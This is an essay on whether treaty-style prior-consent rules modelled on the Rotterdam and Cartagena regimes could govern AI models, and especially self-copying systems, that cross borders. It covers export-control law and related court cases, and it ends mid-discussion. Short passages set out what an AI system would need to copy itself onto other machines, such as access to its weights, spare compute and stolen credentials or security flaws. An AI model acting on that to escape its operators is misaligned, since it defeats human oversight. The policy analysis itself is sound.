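# When a self-copying AI system crosses a border: location, movement and prior consent

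## Prior consent, and what it means for software to be somewhere

A consent regime is a set of rules under which a hazardous item may enter a state only after that state has received notice and agreed. States have made such rules for dangerous chemicals and genetically modified organisms, among other things. These rules assume that the item is first outside the country and then inside it, which is rarely in doubt for chemicals or seeds. Whether a similar rule could work for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for an AI system that can copy itself from one machine to another, depends on whether that assumption holds.

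The Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals and pesticides is a simple example of prior consent. States adopted it in 1998 and it entered into force in February 2004, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Rotterdam Convention*. Each importing state records whether it is willing to receive future shipments of a listed chemical, the convention's secretariat circulates the answers, and exporting states must ensure that their exporters respect them. The Rotterdam Convention's *How it works* calls this procedure prior informed consent. The convention does not ban trade in the chemicals it lists. According to *Rotterdam Convention (PIC)*, a page from the German environment ministry (BMUV), the exporters are generally industrialised countries, while the importers are often developing or emerging economies that lack the capacity to evaluate and monitor what arrives. A consent rule addresses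 this imbalance by giving importing states information that the exporting side already has and letting them refuse shipments before they arrive.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which states adopted in Montreal in January 2000, applies the same thinking to living modified organisms, roughly those with new combinations of genes made by modern biotechnology. Its consent procedure, advance informed agreement, is set out in Articles 7 to 10 of the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000). The procedure must be completed before the first intentional shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment. The exporting state notifies the importing state's authority in writing, or requires the exporter to do so, and the importing state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. Within 270 days of receiving the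 notice, the importing state must approve the import (with or without conditions), prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the period. It must base its decision on a risk assessment, but it may refuse the import even if the harm is scientifically uncertain. Missing either deadline does not amount to consent, although the importing state may choose at the start to let the shipment proceed after at least 90 days without a further written decision.

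Rotterdam works from a list and standing answers, while Cartagena reviews one organism at a time. The Cartagena method suits a novel hazard better, because a hazard can't be listed before someone has examined it, but it is slow. Developers of AI models often replace a version within months, so the version under review could easily be replaced before the 270 days are up.

### Files, running copies and remote use

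An AI model of the kind at issue is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A number on each connection sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training adjusts these numbers until the network gives useful outputs. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, describes the first and most computationally demanding stage of training as the work of thousands of specialised chips over months. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called weights, which make up the model together with the software that runs it. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Although the weights are expensive to produce, copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original where it was.

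A stored model file does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of suitable processors and starts a program that passes inputs through it. Each running copy of a model is called an instance. One file can produce thousands of instances on machines in several countries, and stopping one leaves the rest running. Each instance has a working copy of the weights in memory, so a model's weights are present wherever it runs, at least while it is running. But a file can also sit for years on a disk in a country where nobody ever runs it.

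Remote access lets a person use a model without storing or running a copy themselves. They send text over a network to a machine elsewhere, and the instance on that machine computes a reply and sends it back. The weights never leave the machine. A country could therefore come to rely on a model without having any copy, stored or running, within its borders.

The developer largely chooses which of these relations are open to outsiders. It may publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them back and offer only remote access through a chat page or programming interface, which makes the model closed. Llerena points out that publication lets the public replicate a model or train it further, which is nearly impossible for outsiders who have only the interface. Publication is also nearly irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. For a consent regime,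 this means that a closed model has an identifiable party who could send a notification, while an open-weight model has an unknown number of possible exporters from the day of its release. A closed model can still be in many places, since its developer can keep the weights secret while holding copies in rented data centres on three continents.

A self-copying AI system is one that can put its weights and supporting software on another machine and start a working copy there. To do this, it needs access to the weights, a machine with enough memory and processing power to run them, and a way to start the program on that machine, such as a paid account, a stolen password or a security flaw.

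A model that people reach only through a provider's interface normally lacks the first of these. This can seem odd, because the weights are sitting on the very machine that does the computing. But all that the model produces is output, and where that output takes the form of commands, they usually take effect on some other computer, from which the provider's weight files are out of reach. An AI agent (a model set up to carry out tasks by issuing such commands) that worked inside the developer's own network, with permission to read the storage where the weights are kept, would be in a different position. So would a system built on an open-weight model, which could download its own weights from a public site as anybody else can. The new copy would then come from that site's server, possibly in a country where the system had never run. A rule about movement "from one state to another" would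 have trouble saying which state the copy had left. (The ability has worried evaluators for some time: ARC Evals, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, was already looking for it in 2023, Llerena reports.)

### One system, three states

Suppose a developer in State A trains a closed model, rents space in a data centre in State B, copies the weights there and runs the model from that site. A user in State C asks the model questions over the internet and acts on the answers. Where is the system?

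Most literally, the system is in State B, the host state, where the machine holding or running the copy is located. This answer is incomplete, since the developer has presumably kept a copy at home. One can also say that the system is in State A, because the people who can alter it, restrict it or switch it off are there, and a government that wanted any of those things done would have to deal with them. For most practical purposes, the system is in State C, because the victim is likely to be there if it gives dangerous advice or helps somebody commit a fraud.

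Which country must be notified depends on which answer a rule adopts. A rule based on the machine's location would require State B's consent, even if nobody there used the model, and State C would not have to be told anything. Yet the argument for consent regimes is that some countries cannot easily evaluate what reaches them, and this may apply more strongly to State C than to State B, which at least has a data centre industry and can send an inspector. A rule based on use would require State C's consent, but it would have to treat an exchange of text as the entry of a hazardous thing, and the exporter might have to notify every country with an internet connection. A rule based on control would place the system in State A, so it would not have crossed a border.

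This choice seldom arises under the Cartagena Protocol. When a company ships modified maize seed, the seed, the farmer who plants it and the fields it might harm are all in the importing country, so consent to the seed's arrival is also consent to its use and to the first of its effects. A closed model's file, running instance and use can be in different countries, so consent to one may not be consent to the others. If the developer publishes the weights and the user in State C downloads and runs them at home, all three are in State C, and the case looks much more like the maize.

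### Earlier proposals to borrow from environmental treaties

Probably no treaty in force requires a state's consent before an AI system enters its territory. Two legal studies, one from about 2012 and the other Llerena's from September 2023, searched existing treaties for precedents that might help with AI. Neither identifies such a rule, but they don't cover treaties concluded since. Llerena mentions a binding convention that a Council of Europe committee was then drafting, but judging by its title, it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than the import of systems. The border controls that Llerena describes for AI apply to exports. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and of the equipment and software for making them. Such controls let the exporting state decide what another country may have, whereas a consent rule would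 let the importing state decide what to accept.

No one appears to have directly proposed a Cartagena-style rule for AI models, either. The closest proposals are in the same two studies.

The earlier one, Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, covers bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together. Wilson considers the Cartagena Protocol only for regulating engineered organisms, and finds it inadequate even for them. One complaint is that the Protocol focuses too much on trade, when the worst accident might begin in a laboratory whose organisms were never meant to cross a border. Part of this argument rests on a misquotation. Wilson quotes Article 4 as covering the "transboundary development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release" of organisms, and infers that every listed activity must be transboundary.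 The article actually covers their "transboundary movement, transit, handling and use", which leaves room for handling and use within a single country. The complaint still holds for the consent procedure, because the official text of Article 7, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, ties that procedure to a first intentional movement across a border.

Wilson's other complaint matters more for AI. Under the Protocol, an assessor estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, but the importing country decides whether the risk is acceptable by its own standards, and those standards differ. The United States, Argentina and Canada grow modified crops on a vast scale, while European countries and Japan have resisted them. With crops, a consent regime arguably exists to protect such differences. They become a serious defect if one permissive country can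 expose every other country to the hazard, because a cautious country's refusal then doesn't protect it from its neighbour's approval. A system that could keep copying itself after one country had admitted it would be such a hazard. The objection is much weaker for a model whose likely harms, such as bad medical advice, fall mainly on users in the country that agreed to it.

Wilson allows that states could amend the Protocol to cover other technologies, but they would have to change it radically, and a new treaty would be better. This treaty would create a body of experts with general regulatory authority, including the power to require permits and to ban a technology outright. Facilities doing sufficiently dangerous research would register internationally, give notice when they conducted or planned certain regulated activities, and open their records to international inspectors. Wilson takes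 this pattern from an American law on food facilities. For AI, Wilson gives the example of a mandatory failsafe in any superintelligent system that controls weapons. The scheme includes extensive prior notice and perhaps prior permission, but an international authority would receive the notice and grant the permission. A facility's duty would depend on the work it does, regardless of where the results may later go.

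Llerena comes closer to addressing movement across borders. Llerena proposes a Global Organization for High-Risk Artificial Intelligence, with parts drawn from treaties on narcotics, nuclear energy, endangered species and the ozone layer. The proposal uses the Cartagena Protocol as an example of a treaty that defines its subject matter and then adds a risk assessment, as a source for an information clearing-house, and as a precedent for penalties in national law. It also lists the protocol's notification and decision articles among existing oversight mechanisms. But its model for overseeing AI across borders is CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, under which each country has a Scientific Authority to assess the effect of trade on a species and a Management Authority to grant permits.

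Llerena uses this pair of authorities to regulate both AI models and the chips used to train them. Each state would prohibit certain high-risk AI systems by default and license their training or release. Its Scientific Authority would assess the likely harm before release, and its Management Authority would grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. For chips, the same authorities would issue import and export permits. Llerena specifies in a footnote that the licences for models concern their use within a state, "not in the trade context". Llerena does not explain why the border permits should cover hardware but not the models themselves, though a remark about nuclear inspection suggests a reason. Nuclear inspectors deal with tangible materials, whereas "a finished model is ultimately just software".

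Under Llerena's scheme, State A in the example would license the model before its release. State A's Management Authority would also judge whether other countries needed to know about it, so States B and C might not learn of the model in advance, and neither could refuse it under State A's licence. Under a separate procedure for reclassifying models found to be dangerous, the organisation's secretariat would warn the developer, the state of origin and possibly the "states exposed to harm by the model". State C could qualify for that warning even with no copy in its territory, but by then its citizens might have been using the model for months.

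## How the Cartagena Protocol decides that an organism has crossed

Under Llerena's scheme, a country could have no say over a model that its citizens were already using. The Cartagena Protocol does give the receiving country a say, but only before a "transboundary movement", so the definition of that term determines whom an exporter must consult. Article 3 defines it as "the movement of a living modified organism from one Party to another Party". A Party is a state that has joined the treaty, or a regional bloc that has joined and whose members have transferred the relevant powers to it. Export and import are narrower terms that cover only intentional movements.

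### The organism and the people who send it

Article 3 defines a living organism as any biological entity that can transfer or replicate genetic material, including sterile organisms and viruses. A living modified organism must also have a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. Modern biotechnology means working on DNA or RNA outside the organism or fusing cells from different taxonomic families, provided the technique overcomes natural barriers to reproduction and is not used in traditional breeding. Modified soybeans for planting therefore qualify, but the oil pressed from them does not, because it contains nothing that can transfer or replicate genetic material.

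The capacity to replicate is part of the definition, but the consent procedure takes little account of it. The procedure applies before the first intentional movement of an organism, and a country that approves the import has to explain how its approval will apply to later imports of "the same living modified organism". This must mean the same kind of organism, since each shipment contains different seeds. One approval can therefore cover many shipments. The plants that grow from the seed, and their offspring, need no separate approval because they began life inside the importing country. That is reasonable if the authority knew that the seed would multiply and considered this in its risk assessment.

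Article 3 of the Protocol defines a transboundary movement as one from one Party to another, except that for Article 17, on unintentional movements, and Article 24, on non-Parties, the term also covers movements between Parties and non-Parties. Sending seed from the United States, which has not joined the Protocol, to a country that has joined is therefore not a transboundary movement for the purposes of the consent procedure, even though the seed crosses a border.

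An exporter is any natural or legal person, under the jurisdiction of the exporting Party, who "arranges for" an organism to be exported. The definition of an importer is the same with the direction reversed. The definition is fairly wide, because a person can arrange a shipment without owning the organism or going near it, but the jurisdiction requirement narrows it. If a trader in one country telephones a warehouse in a second country and orders seed sent from there to a third, the trader may not be under the second country's jurisdiction, and its government might have to treat the warehouse as the exporter instead. A developer who ordered a model copied from one foreign data centre to another would be in much the same position as the trader.

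### From notification to decision

Suppose a company in Brazil wants to send modified maize seed to a distributor in Kenya for planting. Both countries are Parties to the Protocol. Under Article 8, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, either Brazil or the company notifies Kenya, and Brazilian law must require the company to supply accurate information.

Kenya's acknowledgement must state when the notice arrived and whether it appears to contain the required information. It must also say whether the decision will follow Kenya's own regulations, which have to be consistent with the Protocol, or the procedure in Article 10. The 270 days for an Article 10 decision run from the day the notice arrived, so a country that acknowledges the notice on day 90 has 180 days left to decide. The count stops while the authority waits for extra information. If Kenya asks a question on day 100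 and the company answers on day 140, the deadline moves from day 270 to day 310. Kenya must give reasons for its decision unless it consents unconditionally.

If Kenya does not reply, the seed normally stays in Brazil, because silence does not count as consent under Articles 9(4) and 10(5). This rule makes the exporter bear the delay, and it works because a crate can sit in a warehouse for as long as the authority needs.

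Not every transboundary movement of a living modified organism requires the advance informed agreement procedure. *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues, 2003) has a separate box on determining which movements do. The answer depends largely on how people intend to use the organism after it arrives. Maize for planting is subject to the procedure, but maize for a flour mill is not. For organisms meant for food, feed or processing, Article 11 instead requires a country that approves domestic use to inform the others within 15 days through the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's information exchange. Importing countries may then decide on imports under their own laws.

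Article 6 exempts organisms destined for contained use, such as work in a sealed laboratory that meets the importing country's standards, from the consent procedure. It also exempts organisms in transit. Seed that lands at the Kenyan port of Mombasa on its way to Uganda may be in Kenya for days, but the procedure requires only Uganda's consent. Kenya may still regulate the transport through its territory. The Parties can also jointly exempt organisms that they consider unlikely to do harm.

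Under the transit exemption, a shipment of maize can be physically present in a country without requiring consent. An AI rule would probably need a similar exemption, since a file sent over the internet may pass through equipment in several countries where nobody stores or runs it.

### Where a Party begins and ends

Article 3 does not specify when a movement begins or ends. A movement of seed might begin when a lorry leaves the farm or when the ship leaves port, and it might end at the edge of the importing country's waters, on the dock or at the distributor's warehouse. The exact timing rarely matters for the consent procedure, because notice and consent must come before all of these events, but it matters more if a container breaks open on the dock.

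It is harder to say where a Party is, because a Party is a legal entity and the Protocol uses different words for the space that belongs to it. The transit provision refers to a Party's "territory", the provision on contained use to its "jurisdiction", and Article 7 to the "environment of the Party of import". These usually coincide on land but may not at sea, and the Protocol does not resolve the difference. Article 2(3) preserves states' sovereignty over their territorial sea, their rights in their exclusive economic zones and continental shelves, and the navigational freedoms of ships and aircraft. It does not specify whether an organism that enters one of these zones has entered the Party.

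A company might tow a cage of modified salmon to a site 100 nautical miles off another country's coast. The site is outside the territorial sea, which extends at most 12 nautical miles, but inside the exclusive economic zone, where the coastal state controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles out. The salmon have arrived if "Party" includes any area in which the state has authority over living things, but not if it means only territory. The reference to the importing Party's environment seems to favour the wider reading, because escaped salmon could breed with fish that the coastal state manages. But a reading that treated every ship passing through the zone as an importer would be hard to reconcile with the navigational freedoms in Article 2(3). Mackenzie and colleagues discuss the relation between those freedoms and transboundary movements in a separate box.

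AI systems would raise this question on land too, because a word like "jurisdiction" could refer to either the state hosting the machine or the state with power over the company running it.

The European Union settled some of these points for its own exporters. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1946/2003* (2003) defines export mainly as an organism leaving the European Community's customs territory, permanently or temporarily. Import happens when someone in the receiving country places the organism under a customs procedure other than transit. Under this definition, a crate that has been unloaded from a ship but has not yet entered any customs procedure is in the country but has not been imported.

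The regulation also defines the exporter more exactly, as the person who has a contract with the recipient abroad and the power to determine that the organism leaves. If there is no contract, the exporter is whoever has the power to send it. The definition does not require the exporter to be under a particular country's jurisdiction, so it would identify the trader on the telephone more easily than the Protocol's wording does. It might suit AI better for the same reason, since the person who can order a copy made may be far from both machines.

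The regulation goes further by excluding intentional movements between Parties within the Community from the term "transboundary movement". France and Germany are both Parties to the Protocol, so seed that a French company sends to a German farm moves from one Party to another under the treaty's wording, but this is not a transboundary movement under the regulation. The exclusion does not cover unintentional movements, so seed that a flood carried across the Rhine would still count. For deliberate shipments, the relevant border is the outer border of the bloc, which can change. When the United Kingdom left the customs territory, shipping the same seed from Calais to Dover became an export.

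A bloc can safely stop requiring consent for movements between its members if common rules protect them all, and the European Community already had a directive on the deliberate release of modified organisms. A group of states with common rules on AI could likewise treat their data centres as one territory. Whether a system had crossed a border would then depend partly on political agreement, as it already does for seed.

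### A mosquito released near a frontier

A gene drive is a piece of genetic material that spreads through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. Normally, an animal with one copy of a gene variant passes it to about half of its offspring. A common type of engineered drive cuts the matching chromosome and copies itself into the gap, so nearly all offspring inherit it. Researchers have developed such drives for mosquitoes, to reduce their numbers or make them less able to transmit malaria.

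The effect is easy to calculate for an ideal drive that always copies itself, does its carriers no harm and meets no resistance. Let *w* be the share of ordinary, drive-free gene copies in a population that mates at random. An insect can pass on an ordinary copy only if it received one from each parent, so the share in the next generation is *w* × *w*, or *w*². If drives start as 1 per cent of the copies, *w* is 0.99, and after eight generations it is 0.99 to the power of 256, or about 0.08, so the drive makes up about 92 per cent. With one generation a month, this takes about eight months, less than the 270 days the Protocol allows for a decision. Real drives fall short of the ideal, and the calculation ignores the time insects need to spread across a landscape, but it shows why a decision made after release may be too late.

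Suppose a health ministry releases such mosquitoes ten kilometres from a border between two Parties. The mosquitoes are clearly living modified organisms. If one of them or its descendants flies across the border, a living modified organism has moved from one Party to another, which is all that "transboundary movement" requires. A mosquito seldom flies more than a few kilometres in its life, so the insect that crosses may well be a great-grandchild of those released, and nobody will have bred it, packed it or chosen its destination.

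The consent procedure applies only if the movement is intentional, in which case the neighbour must receive notice and agree beforehand. Unintentional movements fall under Article 17. A Party that knows of a release in its jurisdiction that may lead to an unintentional movement likely to cause significant harm must take steps to notify the states that may be affected. Those states are entitled to consultation about how to respond, but the article gives them no power to refuse the movement.

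Third World Network, an advocacy group, argued in 2024 that because gene drives spread themselves, transboundary movement is almost inevitable, which challenges existing consent procedures. Most modified organisms released so far are annual crops, which growers try to keep from spreading. Gene drive developers want their organisms to spread and persist in wild populations, and nobody can recall the organisms if something goes wrong. One could go further and argue that the release is itself an intentional movement. Many legal systems treat a consequence as intended if the person acting knew it was practically certain, and the ministry knows that the mosquitoes will cross. Its project also works partly because they spread.

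The Protocol's text gives good support to the view that a crossing can be foreseen without being intentional. Article 7 requires an intentional movement "for intentional introduction into the environment of the Party of import", so the person responsible must apparently want the organism to end up in the other country. A ministry that releases mosquitoes only to protect its own villages might be content if none crossed the border. Article 17 also supports this reading, because its duty to warn covers releases that may lead to an unintentional crossing. If foreseeing a crossing always made it intentional, Article 17 would apply to little besides unforeseen crossings. The drafters therefore seem to have thought that a government could foresee a crossing without intending it.

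The wording probably favours the narrower reading for a ministry with purely domestic aims. That reading is much less convincing for a programme whose stated aim is to eliminate a mosquito species from a whole region, because the programme would fail if the insects stayed on one side of the border. The narrower reading is also awkward because a ministry that releases an organism designed to spread may only have to give warning, while a company must obtain consent for maize that mostly stays where farmers plant it.

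Treating the release as an intentional movement would also create difficulties. Consent would have to come before the release, because a later refusal could not bring the mosquitoes back. The ministry would have to decide how many countries to ask. The immediate neighbour is an obvious case, but the mosquitoes might reach a third country two years later and a fourth after that. Requiring consent from all of them would address Wilson's complaint that one permissive country could expose every other country to a hazard, but it would also let one cautious country block a malaria programme that the others wanted.

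The Parties' recent work on gene drives has focused on risk assessment. In a 2024 decision, they called for training in risk assessment, particularly for organisms containing engineered gene drives, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's text. They also had voluntary guidance on assessing such organisms case by case. In October 2025 the convention's scientific advisory body drafted a further decision for the Protocol's 2026 meeting. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *27th Session of the CBD Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice* (2025) reports that Norway, Germany and Mexico were among those who favoured more guidance, while Brazil, New Zealand and others considered the existing guidance sufficient.

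The delegates sent forward a draft with much of its text in square brackets, which mark wording they have not agreed on. The bracketed proposals included a new expert group and up to two new voluntary guidance documents. One of the seven candidate topics was organisms with genome-editing machinery to control pests or pathogens. The draft also asked the convention's secretariat to keep collecting experience with the gene-drive guidance. These measures would help an authority estimate how far a mosquito might spread and what it might do, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account mentions no proposal on whether releasing it counts as an intentional movement.

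The 2026 meeting took place in Yerevan as part of a larger biodiversity conference. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), a press release from the closing day, lists the risk assessment of living modified organisms among the subjects on which the conference adopted decisions. If that decision covered only the subjects in the draft, the dispute over intention remains open.

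### What a shipment of seed makes easy

The procedure works well for the crate partly because of physical facts that the Protocol doesn't need to mention. The most basic is that a crate is in one place at a time. When it reaches Kenya it is no longer in Brazil, so "from one Party to another" describes a single event. When a file is copied to a second country, the original remains in the first, so nobody will notice anything missing. Sending the copy back would achieve nothing unless somebody also deleted the one in the second country.

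Seed also needs a carrier, which normally passes a checkpoint. When a ship reaches port, an inspector can open the crate and compare its contents with the notification. Mosquitoes can fly across a border without passing a checkpoint. Network operators carry files, but may not know what the files contain, particularly if the sender has encrypted them. Losing the checkpoint is a serious problem for a consent rule, but the rule may still work. A government can require the exporter to ask first and punish one who doesn't, as long as it can find out later what happened.

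A sender is harder to dispense with, because someone has to know about a movement in advance to give notice of it. The mosquito release is an intermediate case, because the ministry knows about the release even if it cannot say which insect will cross, or when. If an AI system copied itself abroad without instructions, there might be nobody who knew in advance, and the system itself is neither a natural nor a legal person under present law.

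Finally, maize reproduces slowly. A field takes months to produce new seed, so an authority that discovers an unapproved shipment may have time to find the fields and destroy the crop. Even the ideal gene drive took eight generations, a matter of months, to dominate a population. A 140-gigabyte file of weights takes about two minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second. The supply of suitable machines would limit how many copies could run, but it would not slow their spread to anything near the 270 days of a review.

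These differences matter most when someone sends information about an organism instead of the organism itself. If a biologist in Brazil emails a colleague in Kenya the genetic sequence of a modified organism, no organism has moved under Article 3, because the file is not a biological entity and cannot replicate genetic material. If the colleague has the DNA made and inserts it into a cell, a living modified organism comes into existence in Kenya without having crossed a border. Kenya's own laws may apply to that work, but the consent procedure does not. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the wider convention deals with sequence data through a separate mechanism for sharing the benefits of its use.

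Leaving sequences out of the consent procedure is defensible because turning a sequence into an organism is difficult. Somebody has to synthesise the DNA, insert it into a living cell and raise what grows, and each step requires skill and may fail. Running an AI model from its weights is much easier. A recipient who has suitable processors and commonly available software can load them and have a working instance within minutes. The weights do nothing until someone runs them, just as a seed does nothing until someone plants it, and in this respect a weight file is closer to the seed than to the emailed sequence. A consent rule for AI that left out files, as the Protocol does, would miss the most common way for a model to reach another country. To cover files, the rule would have to count the arrival of a copy as an import even though the original never left.

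## Sending a model's weights to another country

If the arrival of a copy counts as an import, a consent rule has to specify when a copy has arrived, who sent it and which state should have agreed. These points are easiest to settle when a developer deliberately sends a closed model's weights to a known machine abroad, and much harder when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

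### From one disk to another

A model with 27 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 54 gigabytes, or 432 gigabits. A connection of one gigabit per second can send it in a little over seven minutes. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary household speed, the transfer takes 72 minutes. Developers often round weights to four bits each, which saves memory but reduces quality somewhat. This shrinks the file to 13.5 gigabytes, which the faster connection can send in under two minutes.

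The largest models take longer to send. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At 16 bits each, the weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. Sending them would take about twelve and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or 75 minutes at ten.

The sending computer reads the file from its disk and cuts it into packets, typically of about 1,500 bytes, so a 54-gigabyte file needs about 37 million of them. Each packet carries its destination address and a number showing where its contents belong in the file. Routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks, pass each packet along one step at a time. Two packets from the same file may take different routes, and a packet from Brazil to Kenya might well go through Europe. The sender doesn't normally choose or learn which countries the packets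 pass through. The receiving computer puts the packets' contents in order, asks again for any that are missing and writes the result to its own disk. The original file stays on the sender's disk, since the sending computer has only read it.

At any moment during those seven minutes, almost none of the file is between the two countries. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal crosses 6,000 kilometres of cable in about 30 milliseconds. At one gigabit per second, the cable holds less than four megabytes, under a ten-thousandth of the file. Halfway through the transfer, the sending country still has the whole file and the receiving country has half of it. This strengthens the case for a transit exemption, because requiring consent from every country along the route would protect those countries from very little.

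Half of a model's weights file normally won't run, because an input has to pass through every layer of the network. One could therefore say that the model arrives when the last packet does, but an exporter could avoid a rule that covered only complete files by having two companies send half each.

The exporter might not need to send the whole model. A developer can change how a model behaves by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. If the original model is already in the receiving country, only the adapter has to cross the border, and it may be a hundredth of the size. A rule based on the size or completeness of the file would not cover such a transfer. A better test would be whether the transfer lets someone in the receiving country run a model that they could not run before.

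### When a transmission is an export

American law has covered files sent over networks for many years. Section 734.13 of the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on goods and technology with both civil and military uses, defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States. Sending weights abroad over the internet is therefore an export, just as mailing them on a drive is. Sending them on from one foreign country to another is a reexport, which may need its own licence. An item that only passes through other countries counts as an export to its final destination, so the location of the routers along the way doesn't matter.

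Under section 734.18, sending or storing unclassified software or technology abroad is not an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to a sufficient standard. The data must stay encrypted from the originator to the intended recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt them. The sender also must not intentionally store them in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data that only pass through these countries over the internet do not count as stored there. A company could therefore keep weights encrypted this way on a disk in a permitted country without having exported them in the legal sense.

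When sending the software would need a licence, section 734.19 of the regulations requires a comparable licence for handing over a decryption key or password if the person doing so knows this will release the software without the required authorisation. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so the event that matters most in law can be a very short message, which an official watching the network for 54-gigabyte transfers would miss.

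A consent regime could borrow this approach. Encrypted weights can do nothing in the receiving country while nobody there can decrypt them, rather like an organism in a sealed laboratory, so the developer could wait for consent before supplying the key. But if the importing state refused, it would depend on the exporter to withhold the key. The importing state would be better protected if the weights stayed abroad until it consented.

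The approach also becomes awkward when no person sees the decrypted file. Some processors can decrypt data inside a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read, so a developer could run its model in a foreign data centre without revealing the weights to anyone there. American law mostly treats a release as revealing technology to a person, and a machine that decrypts weights for its own use arguably doesn't reveal them to anyone. This result would be sensible if the aim were to stop foreigners from learning how to build the model. But under a consent regime concerned with what the model might do, the system has entered the country once it starts running there.

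Under the European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, an export can occur earlier. The regulation defines export to include sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, and also making it available electronically to people outside that territory. If a company in Paris puts listed software on a French server and gives a customer in Brazil the password, it has exported the software even if the customer never downloads it. The exporter is whoever decides to transmit the software or make it available. The regulation's text has no counterpart to the American exclusion for encrypted transfers.

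Basing a consent rule on "making available" has a practical advantage, because somebody decides to make the weights available at a known time, before any copy has left. It also fits the EU's rule for modified organisms, under which the exporter can be the person with the power to send them. But it would require consent for some copies that never reach another country.

### The American control on closed weights

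These definitions only determine what counts as an export. Whether an export needs a licence depends largely on whether the item is on a control list, and for a time the American list had an entry for model weights.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added that entry, numbered 4E091, in January 2025 as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule). According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations, including any later training to adapt them. Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, and officials would presume refusal for most countries. The bureau did not believe that any existing model met the criteria, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

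The control could also apply to weights that had never been in the United States. If a developer abroad trained or modified a sufficiently advanced closed model on certain chips or computers subject to American rules, the weights fell under those rules too. A company that trained such a model in State B could therefore need permission from the US government to send it to State C.

The control exempted models whose weights the developer had published, as well as closed models trained with less computing than the most powerful published one. Suppose a closed model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which put it under the control. If another company then published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, the closed model would become exempt, although neither its abilities nor its location had changed. This makes sense if the aim is to keep a capability from foreigners who lack it, since they could now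 download something at least as powerful. It would make much less sense in a consent regime, because a country might object to both models.

Nobody ever had to comply with the control. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to a decision by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the bureau's enforcement officials were told not to enforce it in the meantime. The entry for weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

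The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about chips in foreign data centres, formally rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and "other regulatory changes implemented by the AI Diffusion rule". It took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule keeps a few of the old one's provisions, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing, but not the control on weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions removed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports that it was removed, along with the rule on weights trained abroad with American technology.

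The removal leaves general restrictions in place, such as those on dealings with embargoed countries and on military uses. The Commerce Department can also restrict a single developer's exports by letter. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, calls this use of the department's powers novel, partly because the department seemed to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A customer of Anthropic has asked a court to set the order aside, arguing among other things that it exceeds the government's statutory authority.

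A letter of this kind is quicker than a general rule and does not need a threshold that anyone can design around. But neither 4E091 nor the letter gave the receiving government a right to be notified of an export that Washington had licensed, or to refuse it.

### How courts have treated software that crosses a border

In patent and copyright disputes, courts have had to decide whether software crossed a border. They were interpreting statutes written for other purposes, so their decisions do not bind anyone drafting a consent treaty. But the parties argued over the same facts that make it hard to decide whether weights have crossed a border, especially the fact that sending a file leaves the original where it was.

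The US Supreme Court considered copies made from a single master in Microsoft v. AT&T (2007). AT&T held a patent on a computer that digitally encodes and compresses recorded speech, and a computer with Windows installed could do this in the patented way. Microsoft sent a master version of Windows to manufacturers abroad, on a disk or by encrypted transmission. The manufacturers copied the master and installed the copies on the computers they sold. American patent law forbids supplying the components of a patented invention from the United States for assembly abroad. AT&T argued that Microsoft had done this, because copying software is so quick and cheap that supplying the master amounts to supplying the copies.

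The court disagreed by seven votes to one. It held that the copies on the foreign computers were made abroad, so Microsoft had not supplied them from the United States, however easy they were to make. The court added that Congress could amend the law if it wanted to cover such copies. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the master disk was in effect a warehouse full of components that Microsoft fully expected foreign manufacturers to use.

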